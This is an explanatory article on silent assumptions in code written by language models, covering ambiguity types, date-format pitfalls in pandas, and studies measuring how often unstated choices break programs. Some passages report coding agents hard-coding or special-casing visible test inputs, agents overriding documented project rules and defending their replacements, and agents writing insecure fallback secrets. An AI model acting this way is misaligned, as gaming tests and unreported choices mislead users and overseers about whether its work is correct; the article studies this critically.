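# Silent assumptions in code written by language models

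## What a silent assumption in generated code is

A silent assumption is a choice that generated code acts on, but that the request did not settle and the model does not report. Requests for code rarely specify everything the program must do, so a large language model fills in the rest with a default, a rule or a constant. It often returns the code without mentioning these choices.

One sentence of instructions leaves enough room for this to happen. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use the example of a Python function that must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of whole numbers and keep the remaining elements in their original order. That can mean throwing out every number that occurs more than once. It can also mean keeping the first copy of each number and throwing out the later ones. Boiled down to a line apiece, the two programs look like this:

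```python
[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]   # drop every repeated number
list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                    # keep the first copy of each
```

Given the list [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the upper line produces [1, 3, 5] and the lower line produces [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Both run without error and fit the request as worded. They produce the same result on a list with no repeats, so someone who tested either one on [1, 2, 3] would see nothing wrong.

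### The definition

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, which presents a tool for listing such choices, defines an "implicit assumption" as a proposition that meets three conditions:

- The prompt (the text that the user gives the model) does not state it.
- The code behaves as if it held.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to meaningfully different code. A footnote pins this down as different observable behaviour on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude.

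Wu applies the definition to a common interview question, which asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a given target. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered with seven lines of code that return the positions of the two numbers. The prompt leaves open whether the user wants positions or the numbers, and a program that returned the numbers would satisfy it just as well. The code also stops at the first matching pair, as if there could be only one, and returns an empty list when no pair exists, where another programmer might have raised an error. Each of these is a decision point, a single question that the request leaves open and the code has to settle.

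The word "silent" adds a fourth element to Wu's three conditions, which is that nobody reports the choice to the developer. Wu says this in the surrounding text but not in the conditions themselves. It matters because a model can make the same choice openly.

For ambiguity itself, Yang and colleagues give a condition in symbols. Let R be a request, 𝕀(R) the set of its plausible readings, and F_I(x) the output that reading I calls for on input x. Then R is ambiguous for code generation only when

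𝕀(R) contains two readings I and I′ such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) for at least one input x.

A distinguishing input is one for which two readings of a request give different outputs. For the duplicates request, [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] is a distinguishing input, but [1, 2, 3], which has no duplicates, is not. Two readings that give the same output for every input do not count as an ambiguity, even if they are worded differently.

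The two papers treat speed differently. Wu counts GPT-4o's choice of a hash map (a lookup table that uses extra memory to save time) as an assumption, which makes sense only if running time is observable behaviour. Yang and colleagues compare only outputs, so under their condition the choice creates no ambiguity where the outputs agree. Comparing outputs is more useful for most of what follows, because people tend to notice a slow program but can easily miss a wrong number.

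### Ambiguity in the wording

Yang and colleagues built Orchid, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), and sorted its ambiguous requests into four types.

| Type | Where the uncertainty lies | Example request | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | One word with several meanings | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern" | A literal piece of text, or a regular expression (a formula that matches many texts) |
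| Syntactic | The grammar of the sentence | Sort a list and return the unique elements "in it" | From [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1]: [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] if "it" is the sorted list, [4, 3, 1, 2, 5] if "it" is the original |
| Semantic | The meaning of a phrase | Remove "duplicate occurrences" | Drop every repeated number, or keep the first copy |
| Vagueness | A missing detail | Return the product of the digits | From 3526: 180 with all digits, 15 with the odd digits only |

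The last row shows how much the formal condition depends on what counts as "plausible". Few people who read "the product of the digits" would think of multiplying only the odd ones. The benchmark includes that reading because a language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the ambiguous requests by rewriting clear ones, and the clear original here evidently concerned odd digits. Human curators checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewritten requests one by one, and each had to support at least two plausible readings. There is no formula for what belongs in 𝕀(R), though, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

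Vagueness overlaps with what many papers call underspecification. An underspecified request leaves out a detail needed to write the program, even if every word of the request is clear.

### Ambiguity in the data

The data can be ambiguous even when the request is clear. Suppose someone asks for the number of days between order and delivery, and the file gives the order date as 03/04/2026 and the delivery date as 05/04/2026. The parcel took two days if the dates put the day first, but sixty-one if they put the month first. The formal condition applies unchanged if R stands for the request together with its data. Wu's categories of assumption include input format and encoding.

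More careful wording of a request can't resolve an ambiguity in the data if the person asking doesn't know how the file was made. Sometimes another row resolves it. The date 13/04/2026, for example, must be 13 April, because there is no thirteenth month. If every day in the file is twelve or lower, there is no such clue. Numbers without units are harder to interpret, because often no value rules out any of the possible units. A 70 in a column headed "weight" could be a person's weight in kilograms or in pounds.

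A wrong guess about data also tends to spread to other programs. Many programs run in a pipeline, a chain in which each program takes the previous one's output as given. The next program receives the number 61 with no record of the date format assumed in calculating it.

### Bugs, inventions and hard-coded answers

Programmers check code with tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected result. Researchers who score generated code usually rely on hidden tests, which neither the model nor the person prompting it gets to see. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people each build one of two small Python programs with ChatGPT and ran every submission against 33 hidden tests. One task asked for meeting times within "typical working hours" without naming the hours, so every program had to pick some. The researchers had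 based the hidden tests on the task description and on rules they considered plausible for the domain, which meant a program could fail by following a different but defensible rule. They therefore treat "unsupported assumption" as a separate class of failure, alongside classes such as missed edge cases and broken constraints.

An ordinary bug is wrong under every reasonable reading of the request. Nandan and Kumar (2025), in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, give an example of code that contains both a bug and silent assumptions. They asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for a function that finds the position of the smallest digit in a string, and gave one worked example, in which the answer for "2025" is 1. Copilot's code returned −1 for a string without digits and the earliest position in case of a tie. Nandan and Kumar consider both choices reasonable,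 though returning the length of the string when it has no digits would also have been reasonable. The worked example fits both readings, which differ only on inputs such as "abcde", where one gives −1 and the other 5. The code also treated every character in the string as a digit, which is a bug because no sensible reading supports it.

In practice, the line between a silent assumption and a bug is less clear. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) collects programs that models wrote from tickets (short written work orders) that leave edge cases unstated. One function splits a sum of money among n people and returns an empty list when n is zero, where the test expects an error. The paper calls this an ordinary bug, while Wu classifies similar behaviour, returning an empty list in place of an error, as an assumption. Both labels are defensible, because the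 behaviour is a mistake only if someone had told the model the rule, and otherwise it is a choice the model made.

Another function from the same collection is meant to keep a number between a lower and an upper limit. Given the number 5, a lower limit of 10 and an upper limit of 0, it returns 10 because of the order in which the code applies the limits. Nothing suggests that the model considered this case. Wu's definition still covers it, because the definition depends only on how the code behaves.

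Code that departs from what the prompt explicitly asked is easier to classify than a silent assumption, because the prompt specified what the code should do. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses the term "requirement deviation" for such code.

The distinction between bugs and assumptions matters to users because assumptions seem harder to spot. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found most bug patterns in generated code easy to identify. The exceptions included unconfirmed assumptions, misunderstandings and omitted edge cases. This is a small sample of opinions, but the result makes sense because a defensible default, unlike a crash, doesn't show users where in the code to look.

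Models sometimes call library functions or import packages that do not exist. The literature calls this hallucination, and it is different from a silent assumption. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as output unfaithful to the facts of the world, meaning existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user provided. On tasks that require libraries, it reports non-existent library features in 8.1 to 40% of responses, from models that are old or small by 2026 standards. Some definitions are broader, such as the one in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which includes "context-unsupported elements" and so could also cover silent assumptions.

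Silent assumptions should be distinguished from inventions because people can check an invention, such as a made-up package, against what actually exists. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, caught between 14 and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on model and dataset. Such a tool would find no error in a program that puts the day before the month, because both date formats are real and the code is valid either way.

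Hard-coded test answers can look like silent assumptions because both may be unexplained constants. Hard-coded answers come mainly from coding agents, which are language models that read files, write code and run it over many steps, often with access to some of the tests. In its report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) defined hard-coding as writing solutions that directly output the expected values, and special-casing as writing solutions that are not general enough, in both cases to pass tests (quoted in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "visible-test overfitting" and lists code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings as typical evidence.

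Code that special-cases test inputs follows no reading of the request. It is right for those inputs, but there is no reason to expect it to be right for others, whereas a silent assumption applies one consistent rule to every input. Such special-casing can be rare. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found two instances across all the problems, programming languages and models in its experiment, both from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, run into one visible test that contradicted it, and added an exception for that exact input. People inspected only the code that a language model had flagged, so the true count may be somewhat higher.

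### Why filling gaps is not the fault

A request that specified every detail in advance would be about as long as the program and as hard to write. In Wu's benchmark of 180 programs, averaging about eleven lines each, every program contained at least two implicit assumptions, and the average was 3.8. GPT-4o identified all the assumptions. Human developers checked only those in a 30-task portion, where they agreed that 110 of 111 were valid.

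Whoever writes a formal specification from an English description must still choose one reading of it, even when the description is ambiguous. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a benchmark whose specifications are written in Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check a proof against them. Anthropic's Claude classified 21 of 80 flawed reference specifications as misinterpretations of the description.

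Extra detail in a prompt doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) finds that omitting details makes code less correct in some cases and more correct in others, and that these effects cancel out when the prompt is otherwise detailed. In one example, a constraint in the prompt had steered the model towards an unsuitable algorithm, and the code improved once the researchers deleted the constraint. Programming teachers have long valued gap-filling. Nandan and Kumar trace the proposal that exercises should deliberately omit details, so that students have to settle on a reasonable interpretation themselves, back to 1978.

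A human programmer who fills a gap in a request with an assumption can mention it, or ask first. Onagh and Nayebi call it "assumption injection" when a model fills the gap without doing either. Model developers have begun to treat this omission as a fault in itself. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists "making unjustified assumptions without informing the user" among overeager behaviours.

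Some choices are bad whether or not the model discloses them. In another of Wu's examples, code generated for a login system protects the passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The code passes all its functional tests. Disclosure still helps, because a developer who reads "passwords use MD5" in the model's reply can ask for a stronger method before the system stores any passwords. Otherwise, the developer has to find the problem in the code.

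## How an ambiguous input becomes a fixed value in the code

Suppose someone gives a coding agent a sales file and asks for the total per month. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the request and the first few rows of the file, which contain dates such as 03/04/2025.
2. It picks a convention that fits those rows, say month first.
3. It writes the convention into the program as the format string `"%m/%d/%Y"`.
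4. It runs the program, which finishes without an error and prints twelve totals.
5. It tells the user that the totals are ready.

The uncertainty disappears at the third step, because a format string can specify "month first" but not "probably month first". The line of code looks the same whether its author found the format in the file's documentation or guessed it from five rows.

Code based on a wrong guess about the order of day and month can run without errors, so running it gives the agent little reason to revisit the guess.

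### Forms the choice takes

Date formats are one case among many. Each line of code below settles something that a request could easily leave open.

| Form | Line of code | What the line takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Literal constant | `total = price * 1.2` | Prices exclude tax, and the rate is 20% |
| Default argument | `def load(path, encoding="utf-8"):` | The file uses one particular way of storing text |
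| Format string | `datetime.strptime(s, "%m/%d/%Y")` | The month comes first |
| Unit | `kg = df["weight"] * 0.4536` | The weights are in pounds |
| Currency | `total_usd = df["amount"].sum()` | Every amount is in US dollars |
| Time zone | `pd.to_datetime(df["time"], utc=True)` | Times without a zone are in UTC, the world's reference time |
| Threshold | `active = df[df["days_since_login"] <= 30]` | An "active" user has logged in within 30 days |
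| Sort or tie rule | `winner = max(votes, key=votes.get)` | In a tie, the candidate listed first wins |
| Fallback in an error handler | `except ValueError: price = 0.0` | An unreadable price counts as zero |
| Type coercion | `df["zip"] = df["zip"].astype(int)` | Postcodes are numbers, so 02139 becomes 2139 |
| Dropped rows | `df = df.dropna()` | A row with any missing value can go |

A reviewer can search a program for unexplained numbers and ask where each one came from. A library's default is harder to spot because it may not appear in the program. For example, the line `pd.to_datetime(df["date"])` uses pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, and doesn't specify the order of day and month. According to its documentation, pandas reads ambiguous dates month first unless the programmer sets `dayfirst=True`, and it does not apply that setting strictly.

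Fallbacks and dropped rows also remove the evidence that there was a choice to make. Suppose a price column contains 10, 20 and "n/a". With the fallback in the table, "n/a" becomes 0 and the average price is 10. If the program drops the row instead, the average is 15. A program that did neither would stop with an error, and someone would have to decide what "n/a" means.

A short program can combine several forms of silent assumption. The login code from Wu, which hashes passwords with MD5, is under a dozen lines long. It raises an error after three failed attempts, a limit the prompt didn't specify. Its session tokens, which keep a user logged in, never expire. The code keeps sessions only in memory, so restarting the program would log everyone out.

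### A year of dates in the wrong order

Take a file with one row of sales for each day of 2025, a year of 365 days. The dates are in day-first order and run from 01/01/2025 to 31/12/2025. The program reads them with this line:

```python
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce")
```

The format string makes pandas read the first number as the month. It can do this for the first 12 days of each month, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 dates. In 12 of these, from 01/01 to 12/12, the day and month are the same number, so the result is correct by chance. In the other 132, pandas swaps the day and month, so 3 April becomes 4 March. The remaining 365 − 144 = 221 dates start with a number from 13 to 31, which pandas cannot parse as a month.

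These counts come from calendar arithmetic, not from a study. The `errors` setting determines what happens to the 221 unreadable dates. The current pandas documentation gives `'raise'` as the default, which stops the program with an error. With `'coerce'`, each unreadable date becomes NaT, the library's marker for a missing time. The line above therefore runs without an error and leaves 12 correct dates, 132 wrong ones and 221 blanks.

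If the program then groups the sales by month, pandas leaves out the blank dates by default. The "January" total consists of sales from 01/01, 01/02 and so on up to 01/12, which are really the first day of each month. The totals for the other months also cover twelve days each, spread across the year. If sales were steady, a chart would show twelve bars of similar height and nothing would look odd. The total for the year would be only about 39% of the true figure, which someone who knew that figure would notice at once.

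Small changes to the call lead to very different results on the same file:

| Arguments after the column | Correct | Swapped | Blank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | Stops at 13/01/2025 |
| `format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce"` | 12 | 132 | 221 | None |
| `format="mixed"` | 233 | 132 | 0 | None |
| `format="%d/%m/%Y"` | 365 | 0 | 0 | None |

The error in the first row is a fairly recent safeguard. Older versions of pandas could switch between month-first and day-first dates within a column. *PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), the design note that proposed the stricter behaviour, gives the example of 12-01-2000 followed by 13-01-2000, which pandas read as 1 December and 13 January with no warning. Since version 2.0.0, pandas has inferred one format from the first value in a column and applied it to the rest. Programmers can still get the old behaviour with `format="mixed"`, which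 the documentation calls risky. On the sales file, that option would leave no blanks to suggest a problem, but 132 dates would still be wrong.

The stricter rule makes the result depend on the order of the rows. If the same file started with the newest date, 31/12/2025, only the day-first format would fit, and pandas would read all 365 dates correctly. The rule also doesn't catch misread dates when every day in the file is 12 or lower. Even with its default settings, pandas would read invoices dated the first of each month, from 01/01/2025 to 01/12/2025, as twelve consecutive days in January.

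An error message can prompt a silent assumption. When a column mixes times that have a time zone with times that don't, pandas raises an error recommending `utc=True`. An agent that adds this setting removes the error, but the code now treats every time without a zone as UTC. If someone in Tokyo recorded 09:00 local time without a zone, the program would place the event nine hours too late.

### What kinds of choice turn up most

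Wu sorted the assumptions in the benchmark of 180 short programs into six categories. The programs contain 3.8 assumptions each on average. Most contain several kinds, so the shares of programs in each category add up to more than 100%.

| Category | What it covers | Share of the 180 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Input format, encoding, limits, type conversion | 86% |
| Error policy | Whether to raise an error, return a special value or carry on | 81% |
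| Performance | Choice of algorithm, caching, data structures | 76% |
| Data format | Type and structure of the output | 75% |
| Persistence | Where and how the program stores data | 4% |
| Security | Login, cryptography, access control | 3% |

The last two shares are low largely because of how Wu chose the tasks. HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections of short Python exercises that rarely involve storing or protecting data, supplied 150 of the 180 tasks. Wu wrote the other 30 to cover areas such as logins, file handling and networking, and deliberately left at least two design choices out of each. All the persistence and security assumptions come from those 30. The security share is five tasks, or 3% of the benchmark but one in six of the tasks Wu wrote. Neither figure is an estimate for everyday programming, where people may ask for logins and databases more often.

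GPT-4o assigned the categories too, so the labels also need some caution. Wu and the other developer who checked the 30 new tasks changed the category of eight assumptions, and nobody checked the labels on the other 150 tasks. The boundary between input validation and error policy caused the most disagreement when Wu drew up the categories, so the shares for those two are less certain than they look.

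Without the performance choices, which rarely change a program's results, the average falls to about 2.9 assumptions per program. In the 30 tasks that the developers checked, 67% of the passages that implemented an assumption were one line long.

### Fixed secrets in larger programs

Short exercises provide little evidence about security choices, so that evidence comes from whole applications. For a March 2026 report, DryRun Security, which sells code-scanning tools, had three coding agents build a family allergy tracker and a browser racing game. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from realistic product descriptions that gave no instructions about security. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes the results.

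All three agents handled the game's token secret badly. When a player logs in, the server issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and it later trusts anyone who presents a token with a valid signature. The person running the server normally supplies the key as a setting outside the program. DryRun found hard-coded fallback secrets, which are keys written into the program for use when that setting is missing. In Python, such a fallback might look like this:

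```python
SECRET = os.environ.get("JWT_SECRET", "supersecretkey")
```

If the operator forgets to set `JWT_SECRET`, the program starts anyway and signs every token with "supersecretkey". An attacker who knows that key can forge a token and log in without a password. Using `os.environ["JWT_SECRET"]` instead would stop the program with an error. A request to "add player login" doesn't specify which behavior is wanted. The fallback makes the program easier to try out on a laptop, which is a reasonable aim, but it is dangerous once the game is public.

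DryRun's scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30 pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). That figure covers all security flaws, so it doesn't measure how often agents write fallback secrets. DryRun used its own product and has a commercial interest in finding flaws, and the study had no human programmers for comparison. The study is better evidence that three different agents can make the same kind of mistake than of how often they make it.

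Invicti, another security company, found the exact text "supersecretkey" in 1,182 of about 20,000 web applications generated by language models, or roughly 6%. Several models had used it. This repetition makes the fallback worse than an ordinary weak password, because an attacker can try the same few constants on many unrelated sites. The count includes every place the text appeared, such as configuration files whose values an operator might replace before launch, so 6% is not the share of applications that an attacker could break into.

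An early choice can also shape later code. In Amplifying's *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build web applications from six prompts, each adding to the code from the previous one. The researchers asked for features such as signed tokens but did not specify libraries or algorithms. Claude Code tended to add more third-party packages, while Codex sometimes used fewer packages and wrote more of the security code itself. Either approach fits the prompts, but by the sixth prompt, switching would probably mean rewriting code that depended on the earlier choice.

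### When the choice turns out wrong

An assumption that matches what the user wanted does no harm. To find out how often a wrong one breaks a program, Jahan and Wang gave a ChatGPT model the 164 HumanEval exercises (*How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?*, 2025). For each exercise, they asked it to list up to three pieces of missing information and its current assumption about each. They also had it write the programs, 17 of which failed the exercises' own tests. The model is GPT-4o in the abstract but the smaller GPT-4o mini in the method section. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

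Jahan and Wang compared each failure with the model's list:

| Cause of the failure | Programs |
|---|---|
| The model listed an assumption, and it was wrong | 4 |
| The model made a wrong assumption that it had not listed | 3 |
| The model listed a correct assumption, but the code broke it | 5 |
| Other mistakes in the code | 5 |

The reported 71% of failures related to assumptions combines the first three rows, and it overstates the share caused by wrong assumptions. In one of the five programs in the third row, the model correctly assumed that the Fibonacci sequence starts with 0, but its code gave an error at that position, which is an ordinary bug. Wrong assumptions account for 7 of the 17 failures, or about 41%.

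The model had listed four of those seven wrong assumptions when asked. In an exercise on sorting numbers by the sum of their digits, it stated that it would ignore minus signs, but the tests required the code to account for them. A user who read that statement could have corrected it before running anything. The other three wrong assumptions would have stayed hidden even from a user who asked for the list. With only seven cases, the split could easily have gone the other way.

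Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, studied programs that pass the tests they are given, so no failed test signals that something is wrong. They took 49 exercises from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, deleted some of the requirements from each description, and turned each deleted requirement into a hidden test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per exercise from the shortened description and one visible test.

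One full description specified returning the unique values in a list in ascending order. The shortened version was only "Return the unique elements in a list." The visible test used the list [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], which is already in order, so a program could pass whether or not it sorted the values. The hidden test used [-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3], which is out of order and so distinguishes programs that sort from those that don't, and every solution that passed the visible test failed it.

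Over the whole set, Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 92.7%. On average, 54.5% of the Sonnet 4.6 solutions that passed the visible tests failed at least one hidden test, compared with 63.5% for GPT-4.1. With so few exercises, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (40.4 to 68.1% and 50.0 to 76.5%) and overlap, so the results don't show that either model is better.

Some of the deleted requirements were impossible to guess, although Haing and colleagues describe these failures as violations of the developer's intent. One exercise requires a list sorted in ascending order if the sum of its first and last elements is odd, and in descending order if the sum is even, but the shortened description specifies only a sorted copy. Another requires the program to swap upper and lower case, but to reverse the text if it contains no letters. Ordinary sorting or case-swapping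 is the right response to what remains of the request. The rates therefore measure how often code misses a requirement that someone left out, and many of those misses are not bad guesses. One person also decided what each exercise was meant to require. The study scored only the code, so a solution counted as a violation whether or not the model had mentioned its choice.

Repeated attempts at the same exercise usually had the same outcome. For 45 of the 47 exercises that counted for Sonnet 4.6, and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1, either all of the model's passing solutions met the hidden requirements or none did. This happened even though Haing and colleagues left the models' randomness setting at its default of 1.0, which allows the wording of the code to vary between attempts. If a developer's first program failed the hidden tests, generating a second one as a check would therefore usually have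 produced another that failed them.

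## Why a model settles on one reading

Haing and colleagues found more consistent results than a model would produce by picking a reading at random each time. Something leads the model to choose the same reading from one attempt to the next and not mention the choice in its reply. There are several plausible explanations, but researchers have tested only some.

### Pressures toward one unflagged answer

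A program has to implement one reading of a request, as the format string did in the sales example. Yang and colleagues call this "forced determinism". It also applies to human programmers and needs no experiment to confirm it. It doesn't explain why a model leaves its choice unstated, because the model can add a sentence about the choice or ask a question before it writes any code.

Benchmarks do little to reward a model for asking what a request means or stating its assumptions. Yang and colleagues list 14 earlier collections of coding tasks and note that most treat each request as having a single intended reading. The usual scoring script runs the program against tests and ignores the text around it. A model that replies with a question instead of a program therefore fails, and a note about assumptions doesn't change a program's score.

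Training can create the same incentive, if developers reward a model only for programs that pass hidden tests. Suppose a request has two readings, and the tests follow the first reading in 70% of similar cases. With one point for a program that passes, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Asks which reading the user wants | 0 |
| Writes the first reading 70% of the time and the second 30% | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 |
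| Always writes the first reading | 0.70 |
| Always writes the first reading and mentions the choice | 0.70 |

Under these rules, the best policy is to write the likelier reading every time, and mentioning the choice earns no extra credit. That would explain why a model keeps choosing the same reading and doesn't mention the choice, but the explanation remains a conjecture because it is derived from the incentive alone, without evidence from any real model. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they received credit for useful questions during training.

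A simpler possibility is that models don't notice the ambiguity. In one case from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models ask questions, the researchers deleted a sentence guaranteeing that a stack of cards is never empty. The model asked no questions and wrote code based on a wrong reading.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it. They showed five models both clear and ambiguous requests, and asked them to judge each request instead of writing code. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 93.9% of the ambiguous requests of every type, but only about half of the requests it flagged were ambiguous. Each set contained as many clear requests as ambiguous ones, so it also flagged about 94% of the clear HumanEval requests. GPT-4 flagged about 64% of the clear ones and 68 to 85% of the ambiguous ones, depending on the type.

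Some of those false alarms may be correct, since Wu found implicit assumptions in every program examined. A model that calls almost every request ambiguous may often be right, but its warnings don't help anyone decide which requests need attention.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, report a similar weakness. They measured how well models separated clear task descriptions from unclear ones, and the scores ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that these models judged ambiguity poorly, although the models are now old. It is less certain that this is why they stay silent, because a model told to write code may never look for ambiguity.

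Instructions also make a difference. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 64 software and research tasks they had built, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two of them, but an agent could find the others in the project's files and records or by running the code. In the paper's running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment has usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice.

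In standing instructions, the researchers told some agents to treat the user's request as the complete specification and infer nothing beyond it. They told the rest to treat the request as evidence, inspect the project, run experiments and ask when necessary. Across eight leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, the first group met a smaller share of the requirements at first submission, with gaps of 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points.

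The two sets of instructions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from permission to ask and how much from searching the project. Liu and colleagues also designed the literal version as a control, and it is stricter than an ordinary user would probably write. Even with the better instructions, the share of tasks in which an agent met all five requirements at the first attempt was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the user supplied the full specification.

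Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts and found 25 in which the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, then defended the replacement through later submissions. An agent can evidently settle on a reading without checking whether the project's documentation has already ruled it out.

### OpenAI's guidance on asking and assuming

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier version, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The spec classed this as a guideline, its weakest kind of instruction, which a model may set aside when the context suggests the user wants something else.

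The October 2025 version illustrates the risk of wrong assumptions with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant should identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

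OpenAI revised the spec again on 18 August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and the removal of outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning. They don't list a change to the advice on asking and assuming, though they refer to other small edits.

This guidance suits actions that do immediate harm, such as deleting files, but is less helpful for a date format. Reading 03/04/2026 as 4 March has no side effect when the agent writes the code. The harm comes later, when someone relies on the monthly totals. An agent could follow the guidance closely and still guess the format without mentioning it. The words "as appropriate" also leave the model to judge which requests need a question, and the models in the Orchid study judged this badly. A spec describes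 the behaviour a company wants, so it is not evidence of how often its models behave that way.

### How ambiguity affects accuracy and agreement

The Orchid benchmark lets researchers compare clear and ambiguous requests directly. It contains 1,304 tasks, each rewritten in four ambiguous versions, for a total of 5,216 ambiguous requests. In a study due to appear at the ASE 2026 software engineering conference, Yang and colleagues had six models, dating from March 2023 to January 2025, write five programs for every request. The tests came from the original tasks, so a program counted as correct only if it followed the original reading, even where the new wording allowed another.

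On average, the share of programs that passed fell by 7.2 percentage points, or about 16% of the original rate. GPT-4 accounts for roughly half of the total loss, and without it the published changes average a drop of about 4.2 points. On tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of exercises that use software libraries, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 27 to 32 points for all four types of ambiguity. On the HumanEval tasks, it fell by 4 to 13 points.

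A loss this large and uniform, in one model and on one source of tasks, may come from something other than ambiguity, such as how the model formatted its replies. It also weakens the paper's claim that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most. DeepSeek-R1, the newest model in the study, lost only 1 to 4 points on the HumanEval tasks.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often two programs written for the same request produced different test results. For GPT-4 on the HumanEval tasks, this "conflict rate" rose from 14% with clear requests to 28% with ambiguous ones. When they pooled programs from five models on 164 BigCodeBench tasks, the rate rose from 51% to 57%, so most of the disagreement between models existed even when the requests were clear.

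The 28% and 57% are shares of pairs of programs, not shares of requests. Five programs form ten pairs. If four programs agree and one differs, four of the ten pairs conflict, and the rate for that request is 40%. If all five differ, the rate is 100%. An average of 28% therefore means that GPT-4's programs disagreed on between 28% and 71% of the ambiguous requests. On the rest, at least 29%, all five programs had the same test results.

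### Detecting ambiguity by resampling

Disagreement between programs can serve as a warning. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this idea into an automatic check that decides when a model should ask a question:

1. The model reads the request and proposes some test inputs, including difficult ones.
2. An ordinary program makes many more inputs by changing these slightly. It might add 1 to a number, repeat part of a text or remove an item from a list.
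3. The model writes several programs for the same request, with some randomness so that they can differ.
4. The system runs every program on every input and groups together the programs whose outputs all match.
5. If there is only one group, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
6. If there are several groups, the model receives one program from each, works out how they differ and writes questions for the user. The system adds the answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

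Suppose a model writes ten programs in response to a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Six keep the first copy of a repeated number, and four remove every copy. Given the input [1, 2, 2, 3], the six return [1, 2, 3] and the four return [1, 3]. The model can then generate a question about whether a repeated number should stay in the list once or be removed entirely. This works without knowing in advance which phrase was ambiguous or having a correct answer to compare against.

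Mu and colleagues applied the check with GPT-4 to 427 short exercises from MBPP. It flagged 140 of them, and the model asked 2.85 questions per exercise on average. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of programs that passed rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. They could see the exercise's tests while they answered, so they knew what the program was supposed to do. A real user might not have thought about the point the model asks about.

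The check can raise false alarms, because programs also differ when one of them contains a bug. GPT-4's conflict rate of 14% on Orchid's clear requests gives some idea of how common that is. The more serious weakness is in step 5. Mu and colleagues explicitly assume that a request is ambiguous if it leads to programs that behave differently. But the method also requires ambiguous requests to reliably lead to different programs. If all ten programs keep the first copy of each number, the user isn't asked a clarifying question.

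### When every program agrees

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption that sampling an underspecified request repeatedly yields programs that behave differently, and found that it often fails. They use the term semantic collapse for cases where the request has several readings but the sampled programs all behave alike. The collapse is benign if the programs follow the intended reading and detrimental if they follow another. Someone who sees only the programs can't tell which kind has occurred.

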